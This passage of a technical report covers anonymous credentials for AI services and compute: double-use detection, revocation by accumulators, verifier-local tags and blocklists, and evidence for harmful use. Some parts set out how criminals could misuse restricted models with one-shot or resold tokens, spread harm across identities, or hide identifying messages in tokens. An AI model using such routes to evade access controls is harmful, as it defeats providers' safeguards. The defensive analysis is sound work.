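| Right to make requests | The registry contains the hash of *k* | The issuer has signed *k* |
| Spending limit | Deposit plus refunds | Signed limit plus refunds |
| Ticket index, point and nullifier | Computed from *k* and the request | The same |
| Refunds | Signed by the provider | The same |
| Penalty | The contract pays whoever submits *k* | The issuer closes the account, keeps a deposit or sues |

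The system from Camenisch and colleagues already works much like this. The issuer signs the user's secret key and a random seed without learning either. Verifiers need only the issuer's public key, so someone who broke into one site couldn't create new credentials, which they could do with ARC. Each use requires 35 exponentiations from the holder and 20 from the verifier. Exponentiation is the step that takes the most computation in this kind of cryptography. The serial numbers use the same kind of function as ARC's tags, so a quantum computer could eventually link old uses to each other.

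An issuer-signed credential is also easier to check offline. Under the blockchain design, a disconnected site needs a recent copy of the registry to check whether a customer still has a deposit. With a signed credential, the site needs only the issuer's public key, although it still may not have received notice of a revocation.

If the issuer held the deposit instead, the customer and other providers would lose the contract's guarantees that everyone can see the money and that it is released only under published rules. The issuer might spend the deposits, go bankrupt, or sign credentials for more units than it can pay for. It could also keep an honest customer's money without proving double use, and the customer would have to sue to get it back. Other providers would depend on the issuer to punish cheats, since knowing *k* would no longer entitle them to any money. A bank could restore some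 of this protection by holding the deposits in escrow, but everyone would then have to trust the bank.

With either version, a group that shares one credential also shares the penalty. *Collaborative Rate Limiting Nullifier Signaling* (Gürel, Şen and Yayla, 2026) points out that standard RLN ties identity, permission and penalty to one secret key. If two of the laboratory's research groups accidentally used ticket 57 for different jobs, they would expose the whole laboratory. Giving each group its own range of tickets, such as 0 to 99 for one and 100 to 199 for the next, would prevent this.

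### Exchanging spent lists

The equation identifies nobody until the same person or machine has both points. If the record from site 3 never meets the record from site 7, the cheat stays anonymous. The laboratory could reconcile its records each night as follows:

1. During the day, each site stores the nullifier, *x*, *y* and proof for every use it accepts, along with the number of units.
2. At midnight, the site puts the day's records in a numbered batch, adds a hash of the previous batch, signs the result and sends it to the other sites and the issuer.
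3. Each recipient checks the signature and confirms that it has all the earlier batches from that site.
4. The recipient sorts the records by nullifier and looks for matches.
5. If two matching records have the same *x*, the recipient treats them as a retry or a duplicate report. If *x* differs, it checks both proofs and calculates *k*.
6. The issuer identifies the holder from *k*, imposes the penalty and tells every site to refuse the holder's remaining tokens.

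The nullifier, *x* and *y* are 32 bytes each, so 1,000 uses need only 96 kilobytes plus the proofs. The proofs prevent a site from framing a holder with an invented second point, so sites have to keep them until any dispute is over.

A site can prevent detection by withholding its list. If one of ten sites never reports and a cheat uses a token at two sites chosen at random, the issuer receives both records for 36 of the 45 possible pairs, or 80% of the time. If two sites never report, this falls to 62%. A cheat who knows which site withholds its list can use the token there and at one other site without ever being caught.

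Numbered batches show when a whole batch is missing, but not when a site has left out one record before signing. A better safeguard is to pay sites only for the uses they report. This gives them the same incentive to report as a shop that must deposit a digital coin to receive the money. It doesn't help if a cheating user pays the site more to hide a use than the issuer would pay for reporting it.

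The issuer can also compare totals. If the chips at site 7 ran for 500 hours and the site reported tokens for 400, someone used 100 hours without a recorded token. Chakraborti and colleagues similarly rely on comparing the coins a cash machine issues with the receipts it collects. They acknowledge that if a machine gives coins to a dishonest user, stops communicating and deletes its records, the bank can't identify that user by cryptography alone. They suggest cameras and small stocks of coins as further safeguards.

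Large networks don't need to send every record to every verifier. If each record goes to 20 of 100 verifiers, chosen at random, two matching records have a 99.3% chance of reaching at least one verifier in common. With 10 recipients per record, the chance is 67%. *AetherWeave* (2026), a design for helping computers find one another on a network, uses the same effect to catch participants who contact too many others. In a network of *n* computers, a participant that contacts more than *s*√*n* others in one round exposes the secret that protects its stake, and its chance of avoiding this shrinks exponentially as *s*² grows. This needs no central record, but the honest computers must be able to exchange messages.

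### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a cheat who cares only about money if

*p* × *L* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability of detection, *L* is the loss that someone can actually impose on the cheat, and *G* is the gain from cheating. Chaum and colleagues apply this reasoning to false refund claims, which they suggest the bank could punish heavily enough to cancel the expected profit.

A researcher who has paid a $100 deposit might cheat to get one extra chip-hour worth $3. If the chance of detection is 80%, the expected loss is $80. Even if the chance were only 5%, the expected loss would be $5, which is still more than the chip-hour is worth.

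If the researcher instead copies the whole allowance, ten sites with enough chips could supply 9,000 units, worth $27,000, beyond the authorised 1,000. At the same chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $33,750, more than eleven times the price of the original allowance. Electisec's *2023 06 RLN* (2023), an audit of the RLN code, notes that the penalty doesn't increase with the amount of spam. Someone willing to lose the deposit may therefore cheat as much as possible before being detected.

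Reducing the possible gain from double use is usually more practical than demanding a very large deposit. The issuer could name one site in each token, lower the allowance, or have the sites compare lists more often. Chakraborti and colleagues' system regularly sends its cash machines a compact list of low-balance accounts, so that a disconnected machine can refuse customers who are likely to overdraw.

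Deterrence fails when a criminal steals a hospital employee's identity, obtains a token for a restricted model and uses it once to write an exploit. If the criminal expects a $1 million ransom, deterrence would require an enforceable loss of more than $1.01 million, even with a 99% chance of detection. The criminal would lose only the deposit, or nothing if that money was also stolen. If the criminal reused the token, the equation would identify the hospital employee.

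The attack needs only one use, which reveals only one point on the line, so double-use detection cannot catch it, however well the sites exchange their lists. Crapis and Buterin propose a separate stake that the provider can destroy when it detects a policy violation, but the provider would first have to recognise the request as a violation.

The condition also leaves out harm to other people. An attacker might gain $10,000 from an exploit that shuts down a hospital, and someone who wants to cause damage may not care about a fine. For access this dangerous, the issuer needs to prevent unauthorised use, either by checking each request online or by using hardware that resists copying.

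### Preventing double use with a smart card

Androulaki and colleagues' design for offline central-bank money combines prevention with later detection. Each user's smart card deletes spent tokens and holds a secret key. A phone does most of the cryptography, but it can't complete a payment without the card's signature, and the card signs each token over to only one recipient.

Wireless connections between cards and phones often fail, so the card will sign the same payment again as long as the recipient hasn't changed. This makes retries safe, much as computing *x* from the message and the site's name does.

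If someone breaks a card and spends its tokens twice, an auditor can identify that person. Each payment includes the payer's encrypted identity and a proof that the encryption is correct. When the central bank finds two deposits that started from the same token, the auditor decrypts the payer's identity at the point where the deposits' histories separate. Unlike the issuer in a line-based system, the auditor could also decrypt honest users' identities. Androulaki and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the key among several auditors, so that no single auditor can use it.

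They tested the system with an NXP smart card, a Samsung Galaxy A34 and an iPhone 13 mini. They used a separate card because app developers can't program the phones' built-in secure elements. The table compares their results with those of Chakraborti and colleagues, who rely on detection alone.

| | Smart card with later detection | Detection alone |
|---|---|---|
| Second use of a token | The card refuses to sign | The merchant accepts it |
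| How the bank identifies a cheat | An auditor decrypts the payer's identity | A calculation from two uses reveals it |
| Reported time | Payer under 0.5 seconds; recipient under 1 second for a token with up to 32 earlier payments | Under 0.1 seconds per operation |
| Main weakness | Someone who breaks a card can spend copies | The second use has already happened |

The smart-card times leave out the encrypted identity. Including it does not change the payer's time but adds 10% to 20% to the recipient's.

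A half-second delay would hardly matter to a researcher starting an hour-long job on an AI chip. The laboratory could give each researcher a card holding 100 units to use at any disconnected site. Researchers could then carry units between sites without the risk of an ordinary thief copying them, although someone who stole a card and its PIN could still spend its units once.

If an attacker extracted a card's secrets, they could spend up to 1,000 units across the ten sites instead of 100. The extra 900 units would be worth $2,700 at $3 each, which may be less than the cost of opening the card in a specialist laboratory. A token for a model that can write working exploits could be worth far more to a criminal group or a state, so a card that protects computing time well might still protect restricted models badly.

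## Revoking a holder the verifier cannot identify

An ordinary revocation list identifies credentials, usually by serial number, and the verifier checks whether the holder's number is on it. An unlinkable presentation (the data a holder shows in one use) contains no such number. If site 3 of the laboratory receives an anonymous request, it therefore has no number to look up in its list of 100 revoked credentials.

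Sometimes the issuer knows whom it wants to exclude. The law firm's contract may have ended, or the firm may have reported a stolen laptop. The issuer knows which credential it gave the firm, but has to get verifiers to refuse a credential they can't recognise. In other cases, a verifier has seen a harmful request and wants to exclude the sender, but nobody knows who that is.

Expiry can end a known customer's access without a revocation list. *Differential Trust* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an anonymous credential that needs a new component from its issuers each period, such as a day or a week. An issuer could revoke the credential by withholding the next component. Such a credential has the same drawbacks as any other short-lived credential.

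### Accumulators

An accumulator is a single value that represents a set. According to *Analysis of Revocation Strategies for Anonymous Idemix Credentials*, which attributes the idea to Benaloh and de Mare, the value stays the same size however many members the set has. Each member holds a witness, a number that proves membership.

Suppose an issuer gives three holders the prime numbers 3, 5 and 7. It raises 2 to the product of these numbers to get the accumulator, 2^105. Each holder's witness is 2 raised to the product of the other two numbers. The holder with the number 3 has the witness 2^35, and cubing it gives 2^105.

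To revoke member 7, the issuer publishes a new accumulator, 2^15. Member 3's witness becomes 2^5, which gives 2^15 when cubed. Member 7 would need a number whose seventh power is 2^15, and no whole number fits.

With ordinary whole numbers, anyone could take the cube root of 2^105 and find member 3's witness. Real schemes therefore compute in a group where roots are hard to find. One option is arithmetic modulo a large *n*, as in RSA signatures. 2^15 has a seventh root modulo *n*, but nobody knows a practical way to find it without the factors of *n*.

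A holder who showed their number would be recognisable at every use, so they instead prove in zero knowledge that they know a number and a witness that match the current accumulator, and that the issuer signed the same number in their credential. Requiring the issuer's signature on that number stops a revoked holder from using another member's number and witness. The verifier learns only that the holder is still a member.

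### When a witness is out of date

Every removal changes the witnesses of all the remaining members, so a holder who has been offline can have an outdated witness. Suppose the issuer removes member 7 on Monday and site 3 collects the new accumulator at midnight. On Tuesday, member 3 arrives with a laptop that has been offline since Sunday. The laptop still has the old witness, 2^35, which gives 2^105 instead of 2^15, so the site refuses a researcher who is still a member.

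A site that missed the midnight synchronisation still has the old value, 2^105, so it wrongly accepts member 7's old witness, just as a site with an old revocation list accepts a revoked serial number. It also refuses member 3 if the laptop has updated its witness without keeping the old one.

Member 3 can repair an old witness without the issuer's secret key. *ORIGAMI* (2023), a design for blockchain systems, gives the formula. The holder finds whole numbers *a* and *b* such that 3*a* + 7*b* = 1, for example *a* = −2 and *b* = 1. The new witness is the old witness to the power *b*, multiplied by the new accumulator to the power *a*:

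2^35 × (2^15)^−2 = 2^(35 − 30) = 2^5.

Member 7 can't do the same, because 7*a* + 7*b* is always a multiple of 7 and never 1.

The holder needs only the removed number and the new accumulator. Site 3 could collect both at midnight and pass them to the laptop on Tuesday, so only the site would need regular contact with the issuer. Taking the data needn't identify the researcher either. *Dynamic Universal Accumulator with Batch Update over Bilinear Groups* (Vitto and Biryukov, 2020) presents an accumulator whose update information is the same for all users.

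The update file is small enough to carry by hand. *A Practical Implementation of ALLOSAUR Revocation That Might Be Privacy Preserving* proposes a format with a 16-character identifier, a hyphen and a 64-character value for each revoked credential. Each entry is therefore 81 bytes, and 10,000 revocations take up 810 kilobytes. The proposal gives 65 bytes per entry because it leaves out the identifier. Processing the update is a bigger problem, because with millions of credentials and many revocations it could take a phone many seconds or even minutes, according to the proposal.

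New members can also make witnesses out of date. If member 11 joins the original group, the accumulator becomes 2^1155 and every witness changes. *An Analysis of Revocation Schemes for Verifiable Credentials* (Plasencia and Watanabe) describes a 2021 accumulator that avoids this, so holders update their witnesses only after removals. This would help a growing AI service that adds customers much more often than it removes them.

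### Proving a gap in the revocation list

A holder can also prove that their credential's number is missing from a list of revoked numbers. Suppose the issuer has revoked credentials 12, 40 and 77. It sorts the numbers and signs each pair of neighbours, including (40, 77). The holder of credential 55 proves in zero knowledge that the issuer signed a pair with one number below theirs and one above, so the verifier sees neither the pair nor the number 55.

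If the issuer later revokes 55, it signs the new pairs (40, 55) and (55, 77), but the old signature on (40, 77) still verifies. *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* (Xie, Song and Cai, 2025) identifies this kind of flaw in a 2021 scheme, where revoked holders could keep using old data. In the paper's own design, the holder instead proves that the gap exists in the issuer's published list. Dating each signed pair would also work, but every holder would then need a new signature each period.

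*Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023) applies the same idea to an ordinary status list. The holder downloads the whole list and proves that the bit for their credential marks it as valid, without revealing the bit's position. As with an accumulator, the proof does not reflect revocations made after the list was published.

### Updating a witness without naming the credential

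ALLOSAUR is an accumulator system in which servers do most of the work of updating a holder's witness without learning whose it is. The holder hides their number in a line, as double-use detection hides the secret *k*, and sends one point on the line to each of two servers. Determining the line takes both points. Each server does its part of the update with its point, and the holder combines the answers into a new witness. With more servers, the holder can use a curve that takes more points to determine.

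*Privacy Preserving Scalable Revocation* proposes a scheme based on ALLOSAUR in which each proof is 304 bytes. A modern smartphone takes 3 milliseconds to produce the proof and roughly 5 to check it. The verifier needs only a public key and the current accumulator, which together take up under 150 bytes no matter how many credentials the issuer has revoked. The verifier should also download a small signed file to confirm that these values are genuine.

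The proposal leaves two steps of the private update as notes to be filled in. An update reveals to the server when the holder last updated, because the server has to know which changes to include. If only one holder has been offline for exactly 31 days, the server can recognise them. A fixed internet address would identify the holder more directly.

*A Practical Implementation of ALLOSAUR* leaves out the splitting step and lets the company that makes the holder's credential software update the witnesses. This is easier to run, but the company can see which revocation lists each holder uses. Engineers working on an open-source standard for anonymous credentials still listed an ALLOSAUR-based scheme as a proposal in Hyperledger's *2024-12-09 AnonCreds Working Group Meeting* (2024).

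An issuer and a verifier can also use revocation to identify a holder. Suppose an AI service wants to know whether an anonymous request came from the law firm. The issuer revokes the firm's credential and publishes the new accumulator, and the service asks the sender for a new proof. If the sender can't provide one, it was probably the firm. *Privacy Preserving Scalable Revocation* calls this attack unavoidable, but notes that the accumulator's changes are public, so an auditor could notice a revocation made without good reason.

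### Certifying a record without seeing it

*Do You Need a Receipt?* (Edalatnejad, Faust and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) uses no witnesses. In its system, called private record certification, the holder asks a group of servers for a certificate that the credential is still valid, and the servers issue it without learning which credential the holder asked about.

One of its ingredients is private information retrieval, which lets someone read a database entry without revealing which one. In a simple version, two servers have identical lists of five credentials, and the holder wants to check number 4:

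1. The holder picks a random set, such as 1, 2 and 5, and asks one server whether the number of revoked credentials in it is odd or even.
2. The holder adds 4 to the set and asks the other server the same question about 1, 2, 4 and 5. (If the random set had contained 4, the holder would have removed it.)
3. If the answers are the same, credential 4 is valid. If they differ, the issuer has revoked it.

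Each server receives only a random set, so neither can identify number 4 as the one the holder is checking unless they combine their sets. But only the holder learns the result, and a verifier has no reason to believe the holder. The servers therefore have to certify the result without access to it. To do this, Edalatnejad and colleagues combine private retrieval with secure multi-party computation, in which several machines calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another.

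The prototype completed the whole process in less than a second with over a billion credentials. The online operating cost was $2.50 per server for a million queries. At that rate, an AI company that required a new certificate for each of 100 million daily requests would pay about $250 a day per server, which is little compared with the cost of running the model.

The holder must be able to reach the servers. At a disconnected site, the certificate works like the recent statement an engineer could fetch with a phone. It has the same delay in revocation but avoids the loss of privacy.

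### Testing a presentation against secret values

In verifier-local revocation, only the verifier needs new data, so a holder who has been offline for months can still gain access. The issuer gives verifiers a secret value for each revoked credential, and verifiers test every presentation against these values.

In a small example modulo 101, the issuer signs the secret number 9 in a holder's credential. For each use, the holder's software picks a random base and raises it to the power 9. With base 2, the result is 512, which is 7 modulo 101, so the software shows the pair (2, 7). At the next use it picks base 3 and shows (3, 89). With each pair, it also proves in zero knowledge that the hidden exponent is the number in the credential.

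With realistic numbers, nobody knows a practical way to tell that the two pairs came from the same holder. If the issuer revokes the holder by publishing 9, a verifier can raise the base of any new pair to the power 9. If the result matches the other half of the pair, the verifier refuses the holder.

The verifier has to repeat this test for every revoked credential. If one test takes 0.1 milliseconds, a list of 10,000 adds a second to each request. That delay is tolerable before an hour-long job on an AI chip, but inconvenient before a short question to a model.

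Publishing the secret also lets verifiers link the holder's past requests. A verifier that kept the pairs (2, 7) and (3, 89) can test them against the secret too, and find that the same holder made both requests. If the laptop was stolen in June, revoking its credential would let verifiers link all the requests the owner made in May.

Per-period tags limit how much revocation exposes a holder's past uses. Each day, a holder computes a tag from their secret and a base that everyone shares that day. The issuer publishes only the tags that revoked holders would produce that day, and the verifier can look up a tag in the sorted list almost instantly. Today's tags can't be used to recognise yesterday's, but the issuer still has the secrets, so it could recognise old uses if verifiers sent it their records.

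With one base a day, though, all of a holder's uses that day have the same tag. The issuer can allow more unlinkable uses by setting more bases, but must then list more tags. For 100 revoked holders and 1,000 bases a day, the list takes up 3.2 megabytes at 32 bytes per tag. *Scalable Revocation Scheme for Anonymous Credentials Based on N-times Unlinkable Proofs* (Camenisch, Drijvers and Hajny, 2016) presents its scheme as the first verifier-local one practical for large-scale use.

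Rometsch, Lehwalder and colleagues (2025) built a more recent prototype on the Ethereum blockchain. As Herbke and colleagues describe it, the holder proves that a token for the current period is correct, and the verifier checks it against a compact public filter. Holders can stay offline. Updating the revocation data costs the issuer between 0.002 and 0.005 cents per credential, or $20 to $50 for a million. The prototype relies on a central ledger to distribute the data, though a technician could carry a copy of the filter into a disconnected building.

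Some verifiers need to keep checking a credential after the holder first presents it. A data centre that rents chips to a drug company for a week may want to know on the fourth day whether the company's credential is still valid. *zkRevoke* lets the holder choose how long a verifier can follow the credential's status. But Herbke and colleagues say that two data centres can link the company's presentations during that time, because both receive the same tokens.

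### Blocking an unknown sender

All these methods require the issuer to know which credential to revoke. A service that has received one harmful anonymous request doesn't know which credential the sender used. With Anonymous Credit Tokens, the service can withhold the sender's refund, but the sender can buy another credential the next day.

Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials (BLAC), which Patrick Tsang and colleagues published in 2007, let the service block the sender's later requests while the sender remains anonymous. Each request contains a pair like those in the last example. If the harmful request came with (2, 7), the service adds that pair to its blocklist. It can block the sender without ever learning the secret number 9.

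The service shows its blocklist to everyone who wants access. Each holder proves in zero knowledge that none of the listed sessions was theirs. A holder with the secret 12 calculates 2^12, which leaves a remainder of 56, and proves that the result isn't the listed value, 7, without revealing 12. The holder with the secret 9 can't produce this proof and loses access. Their other past requests stay unlinkable because the list contains only the session, not the secret.

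The block lasts only if the sender can't get a credential with a new secret. The issuer therefore has to check identities and allow each person one secret at a time. OpenAI and Anthropic already check identities for their restricted programmes. The check would happen only at issuance, so the companies would know who had access but not who sent which request.

BLAC shows that a verifier can deny access to a particular holder without knowing the holder's real-world identity, although IETF's draft on anonymous bots treats deny lists as dependent on that identity. But the draft is right that the verifier can't audit the holder's other activity, which matters when each request looks harmless by itself.

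BLAC's main drawback is that the proof grows with every blocked session. One attacker who sends ten harmful requests before the first block can add ten entries, and every honest holder then has to prove that none of them is theirs. If each entry takes the holder a millisecond, a list of 10,000 adds ten seconds to every request. Letting old entries expire would keep the list short, but would also let blocked holders return.

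A disconnected site can use this method because it can give its list directly to the visitor. However, a sender blocked at site 3 can still use site 7 until the two sites merge their lists at midnight.

A dishonest service could also use the list to link requests. It could show one visitor a list containing only last Tuesday's session about a planned merger. If the visitor can't prove that the session wasn't theirs, or leaves as soon as they see the list, the service has evidence that it was. Holders need a way to check that everyone receives the same list, much as holders of Anonymous Credit Tokens need to check that everyone has the same context label.

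### Direct anonymous attestation and EPID

Computer makers have already put anonymous revocation into hardware. Many computers contain a small security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). An ordinary attestation from a TPM could identify the computer to every service it contacted. Li and colleagues note that the TPM specification includes direct anonymous attestation, which lets the chip prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is.

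The chip's secret number never leaves the hardware, and even the issuer doesn't know it, so no one can compile a revocation list of secrets for customers whose contracts have ended. But if an attacker extracts and publishes a chip's secret, verifiers can add it to a list and test presentations against it, as in verifier-local revocation. They can't detect an extraction that the attacker doesn't disclose.

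The chip can use a random base each time, or a base calculated from the verifier's name. With the second option, a verifier sees the same pseudonym at every visit, while other verifiers see different ones that nobody can connect to it. This is a useful compromise for AI services because a provider could notice that one pseudonym had asked 20 related questions and block it, without learning whose it was or what the same person had asked another provider.

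Intel extended the method in its Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which it built into processors and used to attest protected memory. EPID has one revocation list for secrets extracted from chips and another for signatures made by chips whose secrets nobody has extracted. As in BLAC, an unrevoked chip proves that it didn't make any of the listed signatures. Intel could also revoke a whole group of chips, but this would cut off the honest owners in that group. Intel's newer server processors attest with ordinary signatures instead.

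A similar method could let an AI chip prove that it has a current licence without showing its device ID. A data centre's customers would then be unable to tell which chip did their work, but the regulator would still need the ID to issue the chip's licence.

### Opening a holder's identity

Blocking excludes a holder without revealing who they are. An opening authority can identify the holder, even after a single use. It works like the auditor for the offline payment cards. Each request includes the holder's identity, encrypted so that only the authority can read it.

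*Frontdoors, Not Backdoors* (Mishra, Chevalley and colleagues, 2026) warns that national identity systems built on anonymous credentials can't detect when a holder lends a credential. An adult could sell anonymous proofs of age online, and no verifier would notice that the buyer was someone else. An approved user of a restricted AI model could sell access in the same way. Removing the anonymity of a harmful request would reveal the approved user but not the buyer.

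Opening a holder's identity lets the issuer close the holder's account, refuse them a new one, or go to court. Blocking allows none of this because it leaves the holder unidentified. To end access after opening an identity, the issuer still has to revoke the credential, and the revocation still has to reach any disconnected verifier.

Holders also have less privacy with an opening authority than with BLAC, which gives no single party the power to identify everyone later. The authority can decide to do so at any time, and a thief who steals its key could do the same for years of old records.

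### Comparing the methods

| Method | Who needs fresh data | Cost as the list grows | Who can identify the holder | Past uses after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulator | Holder and verifier | Proofs stay the same size; updating an old witness takes longer | Nobody from the proof alone; issuer and verifier together can test a suspect | Stay unlinkable |
| Private record certification | Holder | Little change for holder or verifier; more work for the servers | Nobody, if the servers don't collude | Stay unlinkable |
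| Verifier-local revocation | Verifier | More tests, or a longer list of tags | Issuer, if it keeps the secrets and sees the presentations | Linkable in the basic version; per-period tags protect earlier periods |
| Session blocklist (BLAC) | Verifier, which passes the list to the holder | Holder and verifier both do more work per request | Nobody | Stay unlinkable |
| Opening authority | Nobody for opening; verifier for the ban that follows | Opening needs no list | The authority | The authority can open any stored use |

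The published performance figures come from different machines and measure different things, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| System | Holder's time | Verifier's time | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLOSAUR-based proposal, on a smartphone | 3 ms | About 5 ms | 304 bytes |
| RSA accumulator | 11.5 ms | 14.3 ms | About 512 bytes |
| Zero-knowledge proof about a hash tree | 380 ms | 6.2 ms | About 200 bytes |
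| Private record certification | Under 1 second to get a certificate | Minimal | Not stated in the abstract |

The two middle rows come from Plasencia and Watanabe's draft, which calls its benchmarks indicative. The draft's estimates of network traffic need even more caution. For a million users with 5% of credentials revoked, it gives 15 megabytes a day for an RSA accumulator and 8 kilobytes for a compressed status list. The larger figure equals 50,000 updates of 300 bytes each, so it appears to assume that the issuer revokes all of these credentials in one day. The smaller figure is too low if the revoked credentials are scattered randomly through the list, because no compression method could then shrink the list below about 36 kilobytes on average.

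Europe's digital identity wallet may produce better evidence. Its technical specifications single out four ways to revoke anonymous credentials, each from either the accumulator or the signed-pair family. In *Comparing Privacy-Preserving Revocation for the EUDI Wallet*, Flamini, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) tested all four on servers and a smartphone, with parameters from a national identity scheme already in use, and found that none was best in every respect.

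Verifier-local revocation with daily tags would suit the laboratory best when the issuer knows whom to exclude. The sites already collect data every midnight, and researchers who have been offline can still get in. A credential revoked at 9 a.m. would still work until midnight, as it would with an ordinary list. To respond to a harmful request from an unknown sender, the laboratory would also need a session blocklist or an opening authority.

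## Proving harmful use and limiting the power to revoke

Before anyone can block or identify an anonymous sender, someone has to decide that a request was wrong. No judgement is needed when a holder exceeds an allowance, because two uses of one token prove it mathematically. Harmful use within an allowance is harder to establish. Suppose a security tester presents a valid, unspent token and asks a restricted model for an exploit against a hospital's infusion pumps. This is ordinary work if the hospital hired the tester, but it may be preparation for an attack if not. The token and the text of the request could be identical in both cases.

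Automatic limits don't catch all harmful behaviour. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) presents a system for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their data. Each organisation sends a list of proposed changes to the model, called an update. To stop one organisation from distorting the result, the system caps the sum of the squares of the numbers in each update. With a cap of 25, the update (3, 4) passes, because 9 + 16 = 25. The update (−3, −4) also passes, although it pushes the model in the opposite direction. The paper therefore excludes harmful updates within the cap from its guarantees.

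### What different records can establish

A provider that hosts a model can log each request with its answer, time and credential. Anthropic combines automatic detection with user reports and acts against whole accounts, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

Such a log shows what the provider received, as long as the provider is honest. If the holder's software signs every request, the provider can't invent one, but it could still leave out the earlier message in which the tester attached the hospital's written consent. A signature also doesn't prove who sent a request, because it only identifies a key.

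Logs also expire. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days, so an investigator who hears of an attack six weeks after it happened may find nothing. A US government agency can ask Anthropic to preserve a user's data for 90 days, but it has to ask while the data still exists.

A chip can sign a statement that it ran software with a particular hash for a certain number of operations. If the hash matches a known model file, the statement shows which model ran and for how long. It covers the prompts only if the software also recorded them.

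Records from a disconnected site are weaker evidence of timing. Suppose site 3 of the laboratory uploads the day's records at midnight and the issuer signs a receipt. The receipt proves that the records existed at midnight, but staff could have rewritten the 10 a.m. entry at any point in the 14 hours before the upload. A chip can make rewriting harder by numbering and signing each record as it creates it, so that a gap in the numbers shows a missing record.

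When a record is missing from the sequence, the issuer doesn't know why. Someone may have deleted it, or a disk may have failed. A complete sequence doesn't prove good conduct either, since the holder could have done the harmful work on another machine that keeps no records.

A sensible rule would treat a gap in the records as a failure to keep them, with a consequence the holder knows in advance, such as no renewal until the site explains the gap. An issuer that treated gaps as proof of misuse would punish honest sites for broken disks, but a dishonest site could delete anything incriminating if the issuer ignored them.

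### How many uses to link

Whether a single request is harmful is often clear only in context, so an investigator wants to see what else the same holder did. The pseudonyms from verifier-local revocation can control which of the holder's uses are linkable. Deriving a pseudonym's base from the date links all of a holder's uses that day, while deriving it from a session number links only the uses in that session.

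| Uses the provider can link | What an investigator gains | What the holder loses |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the single request | The request and its answer | Only what the request itself reveals |
| One session | The questions before and after it | The privacy of one piece of work |
| One day | A count of suspicious requests across sessions | The separation between different matters handled that day |
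| Everything by one holder | A history that separates one lapse from a habit | A long-term profile, which one identification attaches to a name |

Linking the requests in a session can help an innocent holder. The tester's request for an exploit looks much less suspicious if the next request is for a report to the pump's manufacturer. Linking a whole day of requests would reveal more. If a law firm asked about a merger in the morning and a director's divorce in the afternoon, the provider could connect the two.

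Permanent linking creates a record that others may want. The US government can use national security letters to request limited information about a user's identity. Anthropic reports receiving between 0 and 99 national security letters, orders and directives in 2024.

However, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that defences which cannot link requests work poorly against harm spread over several identities. Linking requests within a session therefore seems reasonable for ordinary models, while a provider has a better case for linking them by day or by holder when a model has dangerous capabilities.

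The provider may be able to link requests that the credential alone would not let it link. In the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal for anonymous API credits, a former Hugging Face engineer noted that the provider can measure how long each answer is and how long the model took to start and finish it. Over many requests, the provider could use these measurements to group requests from the same customer.

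The holder's own device could also break the promise. *Privacy Pass is Anamorphic* (Kutyłowski and Sobolewski) shows that a device can hide an identifying message in Privacy Pass tokens by replacing the protocol's random numbers with values that only look random. Anyone with the right key can read the message, but an auditor can't detect it, even with the issuer's private key.

This result is awkward for systems that rely on tamper-resistant cards to prevent copying, because the same protection stops holders from inspecting what their cards do. For publicly verifiable tokens, a separate program can destroy the hidden message by replacing the random values before they leave the holder's computer. Kutyłowski and Sobolewski give methods for the other variants that still work after this replacement, and they also suggest a lawful use for the hidden message, in which several independent parties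 would have to agree before anyone could read it.

### VeilFL's two stages of identification

A false accusation is most dangerous when the accuser can fabricate the evidence. Systems usually prevent this by letting the holder choose a secret that the issuer never sees, and accepting only evidence that could not have been produced without that secret. VeilFL combines this protection with a procedure that links a holder's faults before anyone learns the holder's name.

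Suppose several hospitals train a model together. The following example again uses arithmetic modulo 101:

1. A hospital picks the secret number 9. An identification committee has the secret number 5 and publishes 2⁵ = 32. The hospital computes 32⁹, which leaves 41, and the issuer files 41 next to the hospital's name. The issuer signs a credential containing the 9 without seeing it.
2. In each round of training, the hospital anonymously submits an update with a pseudonym for that round. It also attaches an encrypted copy of 2⁹, which leaves 7.
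3. Two servers check the update. Each receives only a share of it, so neither can read it alone. If the hospital submits two different updates in one round, or the update exceeds the cap, both servers sign a fault record and post it to a public log.
4. A tracing committee checks the record and decrypts the 7. Every fault by this hospital gives 7, so the log can count them without a name.
5. After an agreed number of faults, perhaps three, the identification committee raises 7 to the power 5 and gets 41. The issuer looks up 41 in its directory.

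The delay before identification is useful because an update can exceed the cap by accident. Nobody opens the hospital's accepted submissions, and they stay unlinkable even after the committee identifies the hospital. Resending the same submission after a lost connection doesn't count as a fault. Renewing the credential doesn't clear the record, because the issuer requires the same directory number each time.

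Mishra and colleagues prove that nobody can frame a hospital that follows the rules, but the two kinds of fault require different amounts of trust. Anyone can check a double submission from the public data, and an attacker would have to work out the hospital's secret to forge one. When an update exceeds the cap, the log can't repeat the private check, so it relies on the two servers' signatures. The proof assumes that the servers don't both lie, because together they could frame an honest hospital.

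The agreed number of faults is also only a rule for people to follow, so enough dishonest members of the identification committee could convert the 7 into 41 after one fault. All parties must see the same log, so VeilFL needs a central ledger, though the ledger doesn't record ordinary uses.

The computation takes little time. In tests on one computer, creating a submission took 2.11 milliseconds and checking it took 3.01 milliseconds. Each stage of identification took less than 4.3 milliseconds, even when five of nine committee members had to take part. These figures exclude network delays and the private size check. In a real case, people reading the evidence would take up most of the time.

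An AI service could adopt the same stages for suspicious requests. Two independent reviewers would have to sign each fault record, and a committee would identify the holder only after several such records. The cryptography would protect holders from forged evidence, but the reviewers could still misjudge a request's purpose.

### Notice and appeal

Holders can't appeal a decision they don't know about. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request because of national-security concerns. An offline verifier should likewise give a refused holder a signed notice with the time, the reason and the revocation list it used. The holder could then show that the list was out of date or named the wrong credential.

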